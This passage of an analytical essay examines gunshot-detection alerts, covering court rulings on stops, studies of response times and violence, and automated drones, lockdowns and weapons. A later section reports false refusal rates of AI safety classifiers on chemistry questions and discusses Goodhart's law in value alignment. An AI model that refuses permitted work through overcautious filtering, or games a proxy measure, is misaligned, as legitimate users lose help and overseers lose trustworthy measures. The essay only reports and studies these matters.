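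If half of alerts are real, and the first person police see after a real alert has a one in five chance of being the shooter, then the chance that an alert leads police first to a shooter is 10%. A 911 call about the same noise makes it more likely that the alert is real, and an empty street makes it more likely that the person police see is the shooter. Most of the facts courts rely on affect one of these two probabilities, although courts don't do the arithmetic.

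The leading case began in Peoria, Illinois, in July 2018. ShotSpotter reported two shots at 4:40 a.m. and then three more. A dispatcher relayed 911 reports of cars leaving and a man running away. About five minutes after the first alert, an officer with no description of a suspect's car stopped the only car he saw on the street. The passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had a bullet wound in his leg and a handgun under his seat. His criminal record barred him from having a gun, and he received a 75-month prison sentence.

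In *United States v. Rickmon*, a federal appeals court upheld the stop two to one. Judge Flaum (2020) compared an alert to an anonymous tip and wrote that the court questioned "whether a single ShotSpotter alert would amount to reasonable suspicion". The court found the stop lawful because of the 911 reports, the danger of the crime, the short time and distance between the shots and the stop, the empty street and the officer's experience on that block. It did not decide how reliable ShotSpotter is.

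Chief Judge Wood, dissenting, pointed out that the officer admitted he would have stopped any car on the street. She added that the shooter could have run into a house or met a driver a block away, and that bakers and grocery workers also drive at 4:45 in the morning. The 911 reports the majority relied on made it much more likely that the gunfire was real, but they did little to single out Rickmon's car because they described several cars and a man on foot.

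Other courts have also looked for evidence besides the alert. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability compared the first four cases in the table when it reviewed the Toledo stop.

| Case | Evidence of gunfire | Link to the person | Was the stop lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People v. D.L.* (Illinois, 2017) | Several 911 calls | Walking quickly two blocks away about a minute later, then fled | No |
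| *United States v. Rickmon* (federal appeals court, 2020) | Two alerts and 911 reports | Only car on the street | Yes |
| *United States v. Carter* (federal court in Washington, D.C., 2020) | Alert | Three men, but others could have left unseen | No |
| *United States v. Jones* (federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 2021) | Alert and several 911 calls | Only person on the street, walking quickly away | Yes |
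| *State v. Nimmer* (Wisconsin, 2022) | Alert | About 100 feet from the reported site, with other circumstances | Yes |
| *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Pennsylvania, 2026) | Two alerts | Near the reported address, with other circumstances | Yes |

The two stops that failed in court, *D.L.* and *Carter*, both had a weak link between the gunfire and the person. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied on "the totality of the circumstances" in a decision TribLive reported as 5–2, and left open whether closeness to an alert in time and place is enough by itself to justify a stop. A dissenting justice accused the majority of avoiding that question and wrote that closeness alone is not enough.

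In *Nimmer*, three justices reasoned that police need less evidence when the suspected crime is more serious, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). This resembles the rule that a greater harm justifies acting on an alert at a lower probability. But a court that applies the rule still needs to estimate the probability, and the public defender's office criticizes the justices for accepting the manufacturer's claims about ShotSpotter's accuracy. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability also observed that most courts had assumed ShotSpotter was reliable.

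Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of stops. Most of these rulings come from cases in which the defendant asked a judge to exclude a gun that police found. People police pat down and release have no evidence to exclude and rarely have a reason to hire a lawyer. In Chicago, officers recovered no gun after 904 of the 1,056 alerts that led to a recorded stop. *Bang!*, a law review critique of such stops, opens with police stopping a 26-year-old on a nearly empty San Francisco street on New Year's Eve, when fireworks are likely to cause more false alerts than usual.

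*Williams v. City of Chicago*, a civil lawsuit that challenged such stops, ended without a ruling on them. Michael Williams, whom prosecutors had charged with murder partly on ShotSpotter evidence, sued in July 2022 with another man, Daniel Ortiz, and the nonprofit Lucy Parsons Labs, according to Chicago Appleseed Center for Fair Courts' *Lawsuit*. In early 2026 the city offered to let the court enter a $500,000 judgment against it, and Williams accepted. The judgment includes no finding that his claims were valid or that the city was responsible. The city had also agreed to pay $90,000 to two men who alleged that officers stopped them improperly because of alerts, WTTW News reported.

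In Williams's own case, police misused an alert in a different way. They concluded from it that he had shot his passenger inside the car, although ShotSpotter's contract warned that the system usually can't be relied on to detect shots inside vehicles. SoundThinking says it told prosecutors that the acoustic evidence didn't support their theory, and points out that the alert led to no arrest at the scene. Police had nearly three months to check what the alert could prove, so the need to respond quickly doesn't excuse the mistake.

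### Ignoring alarms and trusting them too much

Experiments have found that people misuse alarms in two opposite ways. The first is to stop responding after too many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real. This works badly because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms, with no way to tell which are real, also ignores three-quarters of the real ones.

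False alarms don't always have this effect on professionals. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined nearly 500 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centers. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at the centers with more false warnings were not slower or less likely to respond to real ones. But controllers can check a warning against their radar, and officers on a dark street have no comparable way to check an alert.

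The opposite error, automation bias, is to trust a machine over better evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and they knew the gauges were always right. These students caught only 59% of the events the aid missed, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they obeyed about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

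Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested something closer to an alert, although the false information came from a dispatcher rather than a machine. In a simulator, 306 police officers responded to a call about a man who then pulled out a phone, the same one for every officer. Of the officers given no further information about him, 28% shot him. The share fell to 6% when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone and rose to 62% when the dispatcher had mentioned a gun.

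A gunshot alert should have a weaker effect than that dispatcher's message because it doesn't describe anyone. The officers at Kenwood High School, who were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, were in much the same position as Taylor's third group.

The field record supports the second error somewhat more, though not in its pure form. The shot on Winchester Avenue fits Taylor's result, since an officer who expected gunfire mistook a harmless bang for a gunshot. Officers who cited alert frequency in stops also read more into the alerts than they contained. But the Toledo case doesn't fit, because the alert was right and the gun was real. Officers also recorded no stop after about 96% to 98% of Chicago's alerts, so they weren't treating everyone near an alert as a suspect.

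Little field evidence shows that officers ignore alerts, but police records would hardly show it if they did. Chicago sent officers to all 50,176 alerts, so any fatigue from repeated alerts would appear as shorter or less careful searches. An officer who glances at the street from the car and one who searches the lawns for 20 minutes can both report finding nothing.

Researchers could use body-camera footage to compare 200 responses to alerts with 200 responses to 911 calls about gunfire, at similar hours and in the same districts, recording how long officers searched on foot and whether they drew their guns. Comparing officers who had just answered several alerts where they found nothing with those who hadn't would show whether false alarms make officers careless. The cameras would have to be on from the start of each response, which they weren't when Stillman and Gallegos drove into the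 alley.

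## Whether gunshot alerts bring faster help or less crime

Gunshot alerts usually bring police to the scene a minute or two sooner than 911 calls do. Whether those minutes save lives is uncertain, and most studies find no drop in shootings. Answering the alerts also takes officers away from other work, which appears to have slowed the response to other emergencies in Chicago.

### How much sooner police arrive

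In Kansas City, Missouri, gunshot alerts came on average 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026) cites this figure from research led by the criminologist Eric Piza and says this lead cut total response time by nearly 12%.

The New York City Comptroller reported that in June 2023, police arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. An earlier comparison showed a gain of about five minutes, but it compared alerts with all critical 911 calls, including those about robberies and burglaries.

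The NYPD objected, fairly, that the smaller figure leaves out the time people take to decide to call. A rough correction is possible. ShotSpotter took an average of 43 seconds to send an alert, so police arrived about four and a half minutes after the shot. If callers dialed as soon as they heard the shot, alerts saved only 55 seconds. If they called 93 seconds after the alert, as in Kansas City, alerts saved 3 minutes 11 seconds.

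Other cities report similar gains. The median response time fell by 1.2 minutes in Durham's pilot area, and police in Camden, New Jersey, responded in 3.7 minutes with an alert and 5.4 without one. But after St. Louis expanded its system, police there took longer to set out and to arrive for alerts than for calls.

Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, used GPS data from patrol cars to time officers' last 500 meters to the scene. For reports of shots fired only, Kansas City officers took 267 seconds after an alert and 391 after a 911 call, while Chicago officers took 139 and 149 seconds. When someone had been shot and survived, Kansas City officers took 45 seconds longer after an alert than after a 911 call.

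Alerts can speed up the search because callers often don't know where a shot came from. In Kansas City, alerts and calls about the same gunfire gave locations 434 feet apart on average, and fewer than half of the pairs were on the same block.

### Wounded people, casings and guns

An alert can help most when someone is wounded and nobody has called 911. In New York, nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings that police confirmed in June 2023. The auditors didn't report how many of those 33 shootings wounded anyone.

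Two Chicago cases from August 2026 show what can happen when police don't know exactly where a shooting occurred. Hecke (2026), in *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision*, reports that officers near a housing complex heard shots and needed about five minutes to find a wounded man. Another victim, whose 911 call cut off, apparently waited 17 minutes. Both places had sensors until 2024. These cases matter, but news reports rarely cover the opposite case, in which police reach a robbery late because they are looking for casings.

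Doctors in Camden examined 627 shootings. Police drove the victim to the hospital in 36% of incidents that began with an alert, compared with 4% of those that began with a 911 call. The doctors found no significant difference in the share of victims who died, although police transport could plausibly save lives.

*Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing* (Chau, Cook and colleagues, 2026) points to a larger benefit in Chicago. The study examined more than 41,000 people shot there between 2010 and September 2024. It compared shootings on either side of the borders between police districts with sensors and districts without, where the streets should be otherwise similar. Victims on the side with sensors were less likely to die, and the difference would mean about 49 fewer deaths a year, according to *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026). But chance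 could also explain the difference, and the researchers calculated that settling the question with a conventional significance test would take about 87 years of Chicago data. The University of Chicago Crime Lab had earlier used the same method and estimated 85 lives saved a year, so the size of any benefit is also uncertain.

Chau and colleagues argue that the sensors may have been worth the money anyway. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so the sensors would pay for themselves by preventing two deaths every three years. The researchers estimate a 70% to 99.6% chance that the benefits exceeded the costs. They got the higher figure by assuming that the sensors didn't cause more shootings.

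This is a sensible way to decide, because a city has to choose long before the 87 years are up, and a result that isn't statistically significant can still be the best available estimate. But the answer depends on whether the city counts only the $9 million fee or also the harm to people who waited longer for police because officers were answering alerts.

The evidence that sensors help police collect casings and guns is somewhat stronger. In Kansas City, police collected 30% more ballistic evidence for a national database in the area with sensors than in a matched comparison area. The database links casings to guns and to other shootings. In Chicago, police were 45% more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in areas with sensors. But Piza and colleagues found no significant increase in the share of shootings that police solved in either city. Linking a casing to a gun doesn't identify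 who fired it, and witnesses may be as unwilling to talk as before.

### The time officers spend

Assuming one officer answered each alert, New York officers spent 426.9 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they couldn't confirm or found to be harmless. That works out to about 13 hours for each of the 33 confirmed shootings without a 911 call. The time is easier to justify when officers find someone wounded than when they find only shell casings.

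The NYPD replied that the city pays no overtime for this because the officers are already on patrol. That matters for the budget, but an officer investigating an alert can't answer another call. Still, 426.9 hours a month is about 14 hours a day, which is little for a city of New York's size.

Chicago devoted far more time to alerts. It sent officers to about 70 a day, and an average of more than three officers spent about 20 minutes on each, or roughly 75 officer hours a day in total. Even at an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost about $2.7 million a year, much less than the contract. Losing the work those officers would otherwise have done matters more than the money.

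### Slower answers to other emergencies

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used Chicago's 911 records to estimate how gunshot sensors affected the police response to other calls. After a district got sensors, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to calls unrelated to gunfire, officers took 13% longer to arrive, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. The paper's 2024 draft, which has the full analysis, gives a 23% dispatch delay across all of the most urgent calls. The delays come to about one minute before dispatch and 100 seconds by the time police arrive.

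A simple comparison of response times before and after the sensors would be misleading, because the police may have become slower everywhere. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in districts that got sensors) − (change over the same period in districts without them)

For example, if the wait rises from five minutes to seven in a district that gets sensors, and from five to six elsewhere, the estimated effect is one minute. A citywide shortage of officers would slow districts with and without sensors, so it would largely cancel out of the comparison. Chicago equipped 12 of its 22 districts, on different dates between January 2017 and May 2018. The staggered dates make the method more convincing, because a local cause would have to appear in one district after another at about the time the sensors did to produce the same pattern. The researchers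 also adjusted for the type of call, the date and the hour.

Several other findings support the view that the sensors caused the delays. Response times in the two groups of districts followed similar trends before the sensors arrived. The delay in dispatch was 27% on days when a district had relatively few officers on duty and 14% on days when it had more. Between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there are few alerts, the delay in arrival was close to zero. We would expect both differences if alerts were taking up the time of scarce officers.

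The result has weaknesses. About 45% of the arrival times are missing, probably because officers forgot to report them, so the finding on dispatch, which has complete data, is more reliable. Chicago also opened new crime-monitoring centers in many of the same districts, on average 73 days before or after the sensors were installed, but adjusting for the centers barely changed the estimates. When the researchers compared only districts that eventually got sensors, the delays were no longer clearly different from zero. They attribute this to losing about half the data, which is plausible, but the result still depends partly on comparisons with less violent districts.

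The alerts could have caused a delay this large even though they took up less than 3% of officers' time, because waiting times rise steeply when nearly everyone is busy. Seventy-five hours a day across 12 districts is about six hours per district, and no district in the data had fewer than 231 officer hours on any day. In the simplest model of a queue, with one patrol car that is busy a share ρ of the time, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ). If ρ rises from 90% to 92%, the wait rises by 28%.

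Topper and Ferrazares also found that with each additional alert in a district on a given day, officers were dispatched 6 seconds later and arrived 8 seconds later. At the average of six alerts a day, this accounts for roughly half of the total delay. Even that half is a little uncertain, because a night with a lot of gunfire probably keeps officers busy in other ways too.

By a rough estimate, delays to urgent calls could add more waiting than gunshot alerts save. An average Chicago district sends officers to about 73 of the most urgent calls a day, or about 880 across 12 districts. If police reach each of them 100 seconds later, callers wait a total of 24 more hours a day. If each of the 70 alerts brings police three minutes sooner, the alerts save 3.5 hours.

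A minute's delay matters more on some calls than on others. Many urgent calls concern a suspicious person or a request to check on someone, while a gunshot victim can bleed to death in minutes. When nobody calls 911, an alert may save far more than three minutes. But the 880 calls include beatings in progress and medical emergencies. Police arrived 69 seconds later at the medical calls, and Chicago's ambulance crews have to wait for the police if the scene may be dangerous.

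The delay would cancel out 49 saved lives a year if it caused one additional death in about every 6,500 urgent calls. Chau and colleagues' estimate covers shooting victims, and Topper and Ferrazares's figures cover arrests, so neither can show whether it does. This is probably the most important unknown in the case for or against the sensors, and researchers could reduce the uncertainty by linking 911 records to hospital and death records.

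### Effects on shootings and other gun crime

Sensors could reduce gun crime if people thought they were more likely to be caught, or if police seized more guns. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared Chicago's police districts with weighted combinations of other areas that had followed similar trends. Police recovered more guns in areas with sensors, but fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings and other serious gun crimes didn't change significantly. Topper and Ferrazares likewise found no significant change in the number of people shot.

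The same research team's final report to the National Institute of Justice had been less favorable to the sensors, estimating 15.6 more fatal and 77.5 more non-fatal shootings in the areas that had them. The increase more likely came from how the researchers matched the areas than from the sensors. A microphone has no obvious way to cause shootings, and the journal article, which used a different method, did not find the increase.

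The table gives the main results by city, from the studies that Piza's team carried out or reviewed.

| City | 911 calls about gunfire | Shootings and other violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | 22% lower | No significant change |
| Chicago | No significant change | No significant change in the journal article |
| St. Louis, after expansion | About 30% lower | No significant change |
| Cincinnati | 45% lower | Gun assaults 46% lower |
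| Winston-Salem, North Carolina | Not given | Violent gun crime about 24% lower |

Mares and Blackburn studied gunshot sensors in St. Louis twice. In 2012 they compared two neighborhoods with sensors to four similar ones without, and in 2021 they examined the larger system, including four months in 2016 when the city suspended it. Both studies found that residents made fewer calls about gunfire, but reported violence didn't fall.

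Fewer calls can mean fewer gunshots, but they can also mean that residents have stopped calling because they expect the sensors to alert police. The second explanation fits St. Louis and Kansas City better, because shootings would probably have fallen too if gunfire had dropped by a quarter. In Cincinnati, calls and gun assaults fell by almost the same percentage, which looks more like a real decline in gunfire.

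SoundThinking itself offers evidence that people stop calling. It cites a city controller's report that 911 calls fell by half after Pittsburgh installed the sensors, and concludes that the alerts are now police's only notice of half the gunfire that people used to report. If so, neighbors would once have called about some of the shootings that only the sensors now report. New York's count of 33 shootings without a call would then overstate how many police would miss if the city removed its sensors.

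The study closest to a proper experiment took place in Philadelphia, though it used another vendor's sensors. Researchers assigned sensors, partly at random, to 17 surveillance camera sites and used another 17 for comparison. Over eight months, police responses to gunfire near the sensors rose by 259%, but confirmed gun crimes did not increase significantly.

Most of these studies could miss a small benefit. The first part of Chicago to get sensors had 104 fatal shootings in about four and a half years. Random variation in a count that size is typically around ten, so a study could easily miss a 10% reduction, even though it would mean ten fewer deaths. The evidence is strong enough to reject claims that sensors routinely cut gun violence by a large amount, but not to show that they never prevent a shooting.

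### What happened when Chicago turned the sensors off

Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. If answering alerts had slowed the police, their response to other emergencies should have improved after the shutdown. *Chicago After Shotspotter*, published in May 2026 by the UChicago Justice Project under the sociologist Robert Vargas, compared the six months before the shutdown with the six months after it. It reported that police responded to the most urgent calls, excluding those about gunshots, 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost the sensors.

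Response times also improved by 2.04 minutes in areas that never had sensors, so the shutdown could account for at most the remaining 2.2 minutes. The project did say that the improvement was about twice that elsewhere, but the headline figure was the full improvement.

SoundThinking objected that the "before" period was mostly summer and the "after" period mostly winter, when crime is lower. Comparing areas removes any seasonal change that affects the whole city equally, but summer may slow the police more in the areas with the most violence. The company used the project's own data to calculate the gap between the two kinds of area for each month. The gap is in minutes, and a positive number means police were slower in the areas that had sensors at the time or earlier.

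| Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +1.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.2 |

The timing does not fit the shutdown well. The areas with sensors had already caught up by July, two months before the city turned the sensors off, and pulled far ahead only in December. If freeing officers from alerts had been the main cause, most of the change should have come by October.

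However, one year of data can't show that the gap follows the seasons either. SoundThinking asserted that a year-on-year comparison would have found almost no effect. The project's site compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, and it does show an effect. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of 1.26 minutes. Seasonal differences therefore seem to account for a little under half of the 2.2 minutes.

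The company's complaint about the missing gunshot calls is weaker. The project left them out because police can reclassify incidents that begin with an alert. Leaving them out is also reasonable if the question is whether people with other emergencies got help sooner, and Topper and Ferrazares's published results exclude them too. But without those calls, the analysis can't show whether removing the sensors was good overall, because it doesn't count any slower responses to gun violence. According to SoundThinking, Chicago police data show that officers responded to gun violence about 2.4 minutes faster when the only report was an alert than when it was a 911 call.

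SoundThinking also argued that the South and West Sides, where the sensors were, are too different from quieter areas such as Lincoln Park to compare. The areas can start from different levels, but the comparison assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown. That is doubtful because violent crime in the former sensor areas fell by 11.3% between the same nine-month periods, and homicides fell by 32.1%. Fewer violent crimes leave more officers free, with or without sensors. The decline is evidence against predictions that violence would surge without ShotSpotter, but other changes, such as the city's violence prevention programs, could have hidden a small harmful effect.

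Vargas told a city council committee that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. He defended looking at emergencies in general because the company had sold the technology to the city as a way to reduce crime. He called the criticisms "not serious" and promised a causal analysis, with data and code, for August 2026. His reply justifies the choice of calls better than it justifies the headline, which many readers would take as a claim about cause.

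The project's analysis is weak evidence on its own, but it matters more alongside Topper and Ferrazares's study, because the two cover opposite events and their estimates are similar in size. Police took about 100 seconds longer to reach urgent calls after the city installed the sensors, and were about 76 seconds faster after it removed them, in the year-on-year comparison.

### Chicago's search for a replacement

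More than two years after the shutdown, Chicago still had no replacement for ShotSpotter. Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised a better system, but by June 2026 the search had stalled and his allies on the city council questioned whether the city needed one, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026).

Chicago voters overwhelmingly backed resuming gunshot detection in a November referendum, CBS News reported in *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days, until December 18, to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026) in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

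Piza thinks the research supports Chicago's original decision to cancel ShotSpotter. In Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, he says that he presented his findings to city officials a couple of weeks before they announced the decision, and that he doesn't know how much he influenced them. His conclusion is reasonable if the sensors are meant to reduce gun crime, but less secure if they are meant to keep wounded people alive, because Chau and colleagues' later estimate, though uncertain, suggests that they help do so.

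If Chicago buys a replacement, it could change how it responds to alerts that come without a 911 call. It could send one car, and send more only if the first officers find something. Or, when few officers are free, dispatchers could put these alerts behind calls for help. This would reduce delays for callers, but it would also slow the response to shootings that nobody reports, where an alert can help most.

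## What follows for autonomous systems that act on a measured sign

A city short of patrol cars could send a drone to a gunshot alert instead, and software could launch it without human approval. In some schools, software already locks the doors when a sensor detects a shot. Chicago officers recorded no stop after at least 96% of gunshot alerts, so most doubtful alerts never led to a recorded encounter. Software that follows a fixed rule acts on every alert, including the doubtful ones. But it also avoids some human failures, such as tiring of false alarms or overlooking a text message.

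### Drones and lockdowns

SoundThinking (2025) promises in a data sheet that when ShotSpotter reports gunfire, "the drone automatically launches". Police have been more cautious. According to SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*, a person in Pueblo, Colorado, has to approve each launch, though the finished system is supposed to launch drones automatically. Pueblo requires approval because of wind, other flights nearby and the drones' range, not because of doubt about whether the sound was gunfire. According to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, a pilot in Omaha can launch a drone in about 20 seconds and may run four at once. Each drone then flies itself to the scene, typically arriving within 90 seconds.

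| Place | What sets off the response | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pueblo, Colorado | ShotSpotter alert | A camera drone flies to the location | A person approves the launch |
| Omaha, Nebraska | ShotSpotter alert | A camera drone flies to the location | A pilot launches it |
| Phoenix Academy, High Point, North Carolina | Indoor gunshot sensor | A request for police enters the dispatch queue | Software |
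| Sheridan School District, Colorado | Indoor gunshot sensor | Every school site locks down | Software |
| Deltona High School, Florida (planned for 2026–27) | A staff member presses a button | Drones confront the attacker | Pilots in Austin, Texas |

Automating the camera drones is easy to defend, because a flight hurts nobody directly and produces fresh evidence, but many flights would find nothing. *Aerodome and Flock Safety Partner to Expand Drone-As-First-Responder Technology* (McNabb, 2024) reports that Flock Safety also links its gunshot alerts to drones that police can dispatch. By Wired's figures for San Jose, a drone sent to every Flock alert would have flown to about 42 fireworks, backfires and other harmless noises in four months. SoundThinking says thermal cameras can find the heat of spent casings, but spent fireworks are also hot, so the video can mislead too.

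Sheridan's lockdown takes about three seconds, according to ASIS International's *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns*. The system starts the lockdown, plays a recorded message in the principal's voice, urges people outside to leave and alerts the police. Because it treats all the district's buildings as one, a single detection locks in about 1,160 students. They learn to open the door only to the police, so everyone has to wait for an officer even if office staff know within a minute that nothing happened.

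Harmless sounds and objects can trigger lockdowns. 5NEWS reported that a high school in Greenwood, Arkansas, locked down after a bathroom vaping detector that also detects gunshots registered a slammed door as one. Sheridan's sensors are probably less prone to this error. They belong to the same product line as High Point's, which detects both the sound and the infrared flash of a shot, according to Police Magazine. Campus Safety Magazine's *Latest In* lists a 15-minute lockdown at St. John Fisher, a university in New York State, after video software identified prop guns as real.

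Deltona's drones are the only ones in the table that can use force. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school planned to install 39 of them, which can fire pepper balls and ram an attacker at high speed. The pilots aim to reach the shooter within 15 seconds. According to The Washington Times (2025), they first order the shooter to drop the gun, then escalate to sirens, pepper balls and flash bangs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, the company had tested its drones only in simulations.

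In these five places, software decides on steps that people can undo, while a person decides whether to use force. This is a sensible division, but little prevents a school from changing it. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection* describes a system that can already lock doors, sound alarms and notify the police automatically once a reviewer has confirmed a gun. Replacing the teacher's button with a camera alert would take some programming but no new hardware.

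### Classifiers that block a request

AI developers use similar thresholds to decide what a chatbot may answer. A safety classifier is software that scores a user's request, the chatbot's reply or both for signs of danger, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. If the score passes the threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it on for another check. The classifier uses the wording as a proxy for the harm the answer could do.

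*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. If errors on different questions are independent, someone who asks ten questions has a 14% chance of at least one wrong refusal at the MMLU rate and a 95% chance at the GPQA rate. The false alarms therefore fall mostly on working chemists, whose questions most resemble a weapon maker's. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, so the researchers attribute the errors to limited capability rather than to the approach itself.

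*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system with two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the chatbot's internal activity that takes little compute. The second is a combination of classifiers that takes more. A high score in the first stage leads only to another check, so the first threshold can be low without annoying many users.

The researchers also measured how often the system refused requests in its first week of real use. This refusal rate is almost the same as the false alarm rate if attacks are rare, but like the 4.29% from New York's subway, it doesn't measure what share of the blocked requests were dangerous. Low precision matters less here than in policing because a refused user loses some time and can rephrase the question, though an attacker can rephrase it too.

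### Weapons that strike when the data match

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The person who activates it can't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Mines work this way, as do some missile defenses.

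Militaries rarely publish error rates for autonomous weapons triggered by sensors. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are an important exception.

Base rates help explain why those limits matter. Suppose a profile matches 95% of military trucks and 2% of civilian ones. In a closed military zone where nine in ten trucks are military, 99.8% of the trucks it matches are military. If the same weapon and software are used on a highway where one truck in 200 is military, only 19% of the matched trucks are military, so about four out of five strikes would hit civilian trucks.

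The ICRC wants a treaty that restricts where, for how long and against what such weapons may operate, and that prohibits using them against people. Limits on place and time keep the base rate from falling after somebody activates the weapon. They don't solve the problem when the target is a person, because a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains legal protection in seconds, and a sensor that measures body heat and shape may not detect the change. Another approach is to regulate the target profile itself. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argues that such rules could stay useful as the technology changes.

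### A poor proxy and a corrupted one

Some proxies are imperfect from the start, and others get worse because somebody aims at them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures into four types. The most basic, which they call regressional, needs no bad intentions. They write the measure M as the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Anyone who picks cases with a high M picks cases with a high G, but also cases with a lot of noise. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the best estimate of the goal is:

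expected G = M × (variance of G) / (variance of G + variance of noise)

If the goal and the measurement error have equal variances, the goal is on average only half as high as the measure suggests. The correction is much larger for threat detectors because real guns and shootings are so rare. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, suggests that this regressional failure is the easiest type to beat because one can "just use Bayes". Bayes' rule gives the right probability that a threat is real after an alert, but it doesn't make the sensor more accurate.

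In the extremal type, very high scores come from unusual situations in which the old relationship between the sign and the threat no longer holds. The lockdown of a Florida middle school over a clarinet is close to this. The boy was holding it like a rifle and, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), wore camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day. Software that picks the most gun-like images out of millions will eventually pick a scene like that.

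In the causal type, the people relying on a measure change it without improving what they care about. A school does this if it turns down a scanner's sensitivity and treats the drop in alarms as progress. In the adversarial type, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them and collect it.

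Threat detectors mostly show the first failure, a proxy that was never very good. The chip bag, the binders, the fireworks and the slammed door set off false alarms although nobody was trying to cause one. There is much less evidence of people corrupting the proxies, perhaps because guns and shootings are rare and few people study how to evade a scanner.

New York's contract score encourages the second failure because it counts every published alert as a success. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the city gave the company a reason to raise a measure that depends on the number of alerts as well as on good detection. The company's record doesn't show that it took advantage of this, but a city shouldn't have to depend on the company's restraint.

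*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the form that applies depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Inflating the number of gunshot alerts would do harm, because each false alert takes officers away from people who called for help.

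*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional type doesn't feel like what Goodhart's law was originally about. That is a reasonable complaint about the name, but the distinction is still useful because different types need different remedies. More sensors and better training data help a gunshot detector tell fireworks from gunfire, but they do little about a contract that rewards extra alerts.

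### Match the force of the action to the precision of the alert

The rule for weighing harms requires stronger evidence for harsher actions, so software should have several possible responses to an alert. A gunshot alert might justify sending a drone, while a drone image of someone holding a gun might justify sending several patrol cars.

The New York auditors' figures are consistent with a precision anywhere from 13% to 95%. Until somebody narrows that range, the software should be limited to actions that would be acceptable at 13%. Sending a drone would clearly be acceptable at that level, but telling officers that they are about to meet a shooter would not.

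Another objection is that mild actions add up. The New York police already send drones to some gunshot alerts, and their drones flew more than 4,000 missions in a year, according to a City of New York report. At Chicago's former rate of about 70 alerts a day, automatic launches would mean more than 25,000 flights a year, nearly all over the same neighborhoods. One flight may barely affect residents, but they would live with all of them. A city should therefore limit the total number of flights as well as set a threshold for each one.

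### Make a cancellation travel as far as the alert

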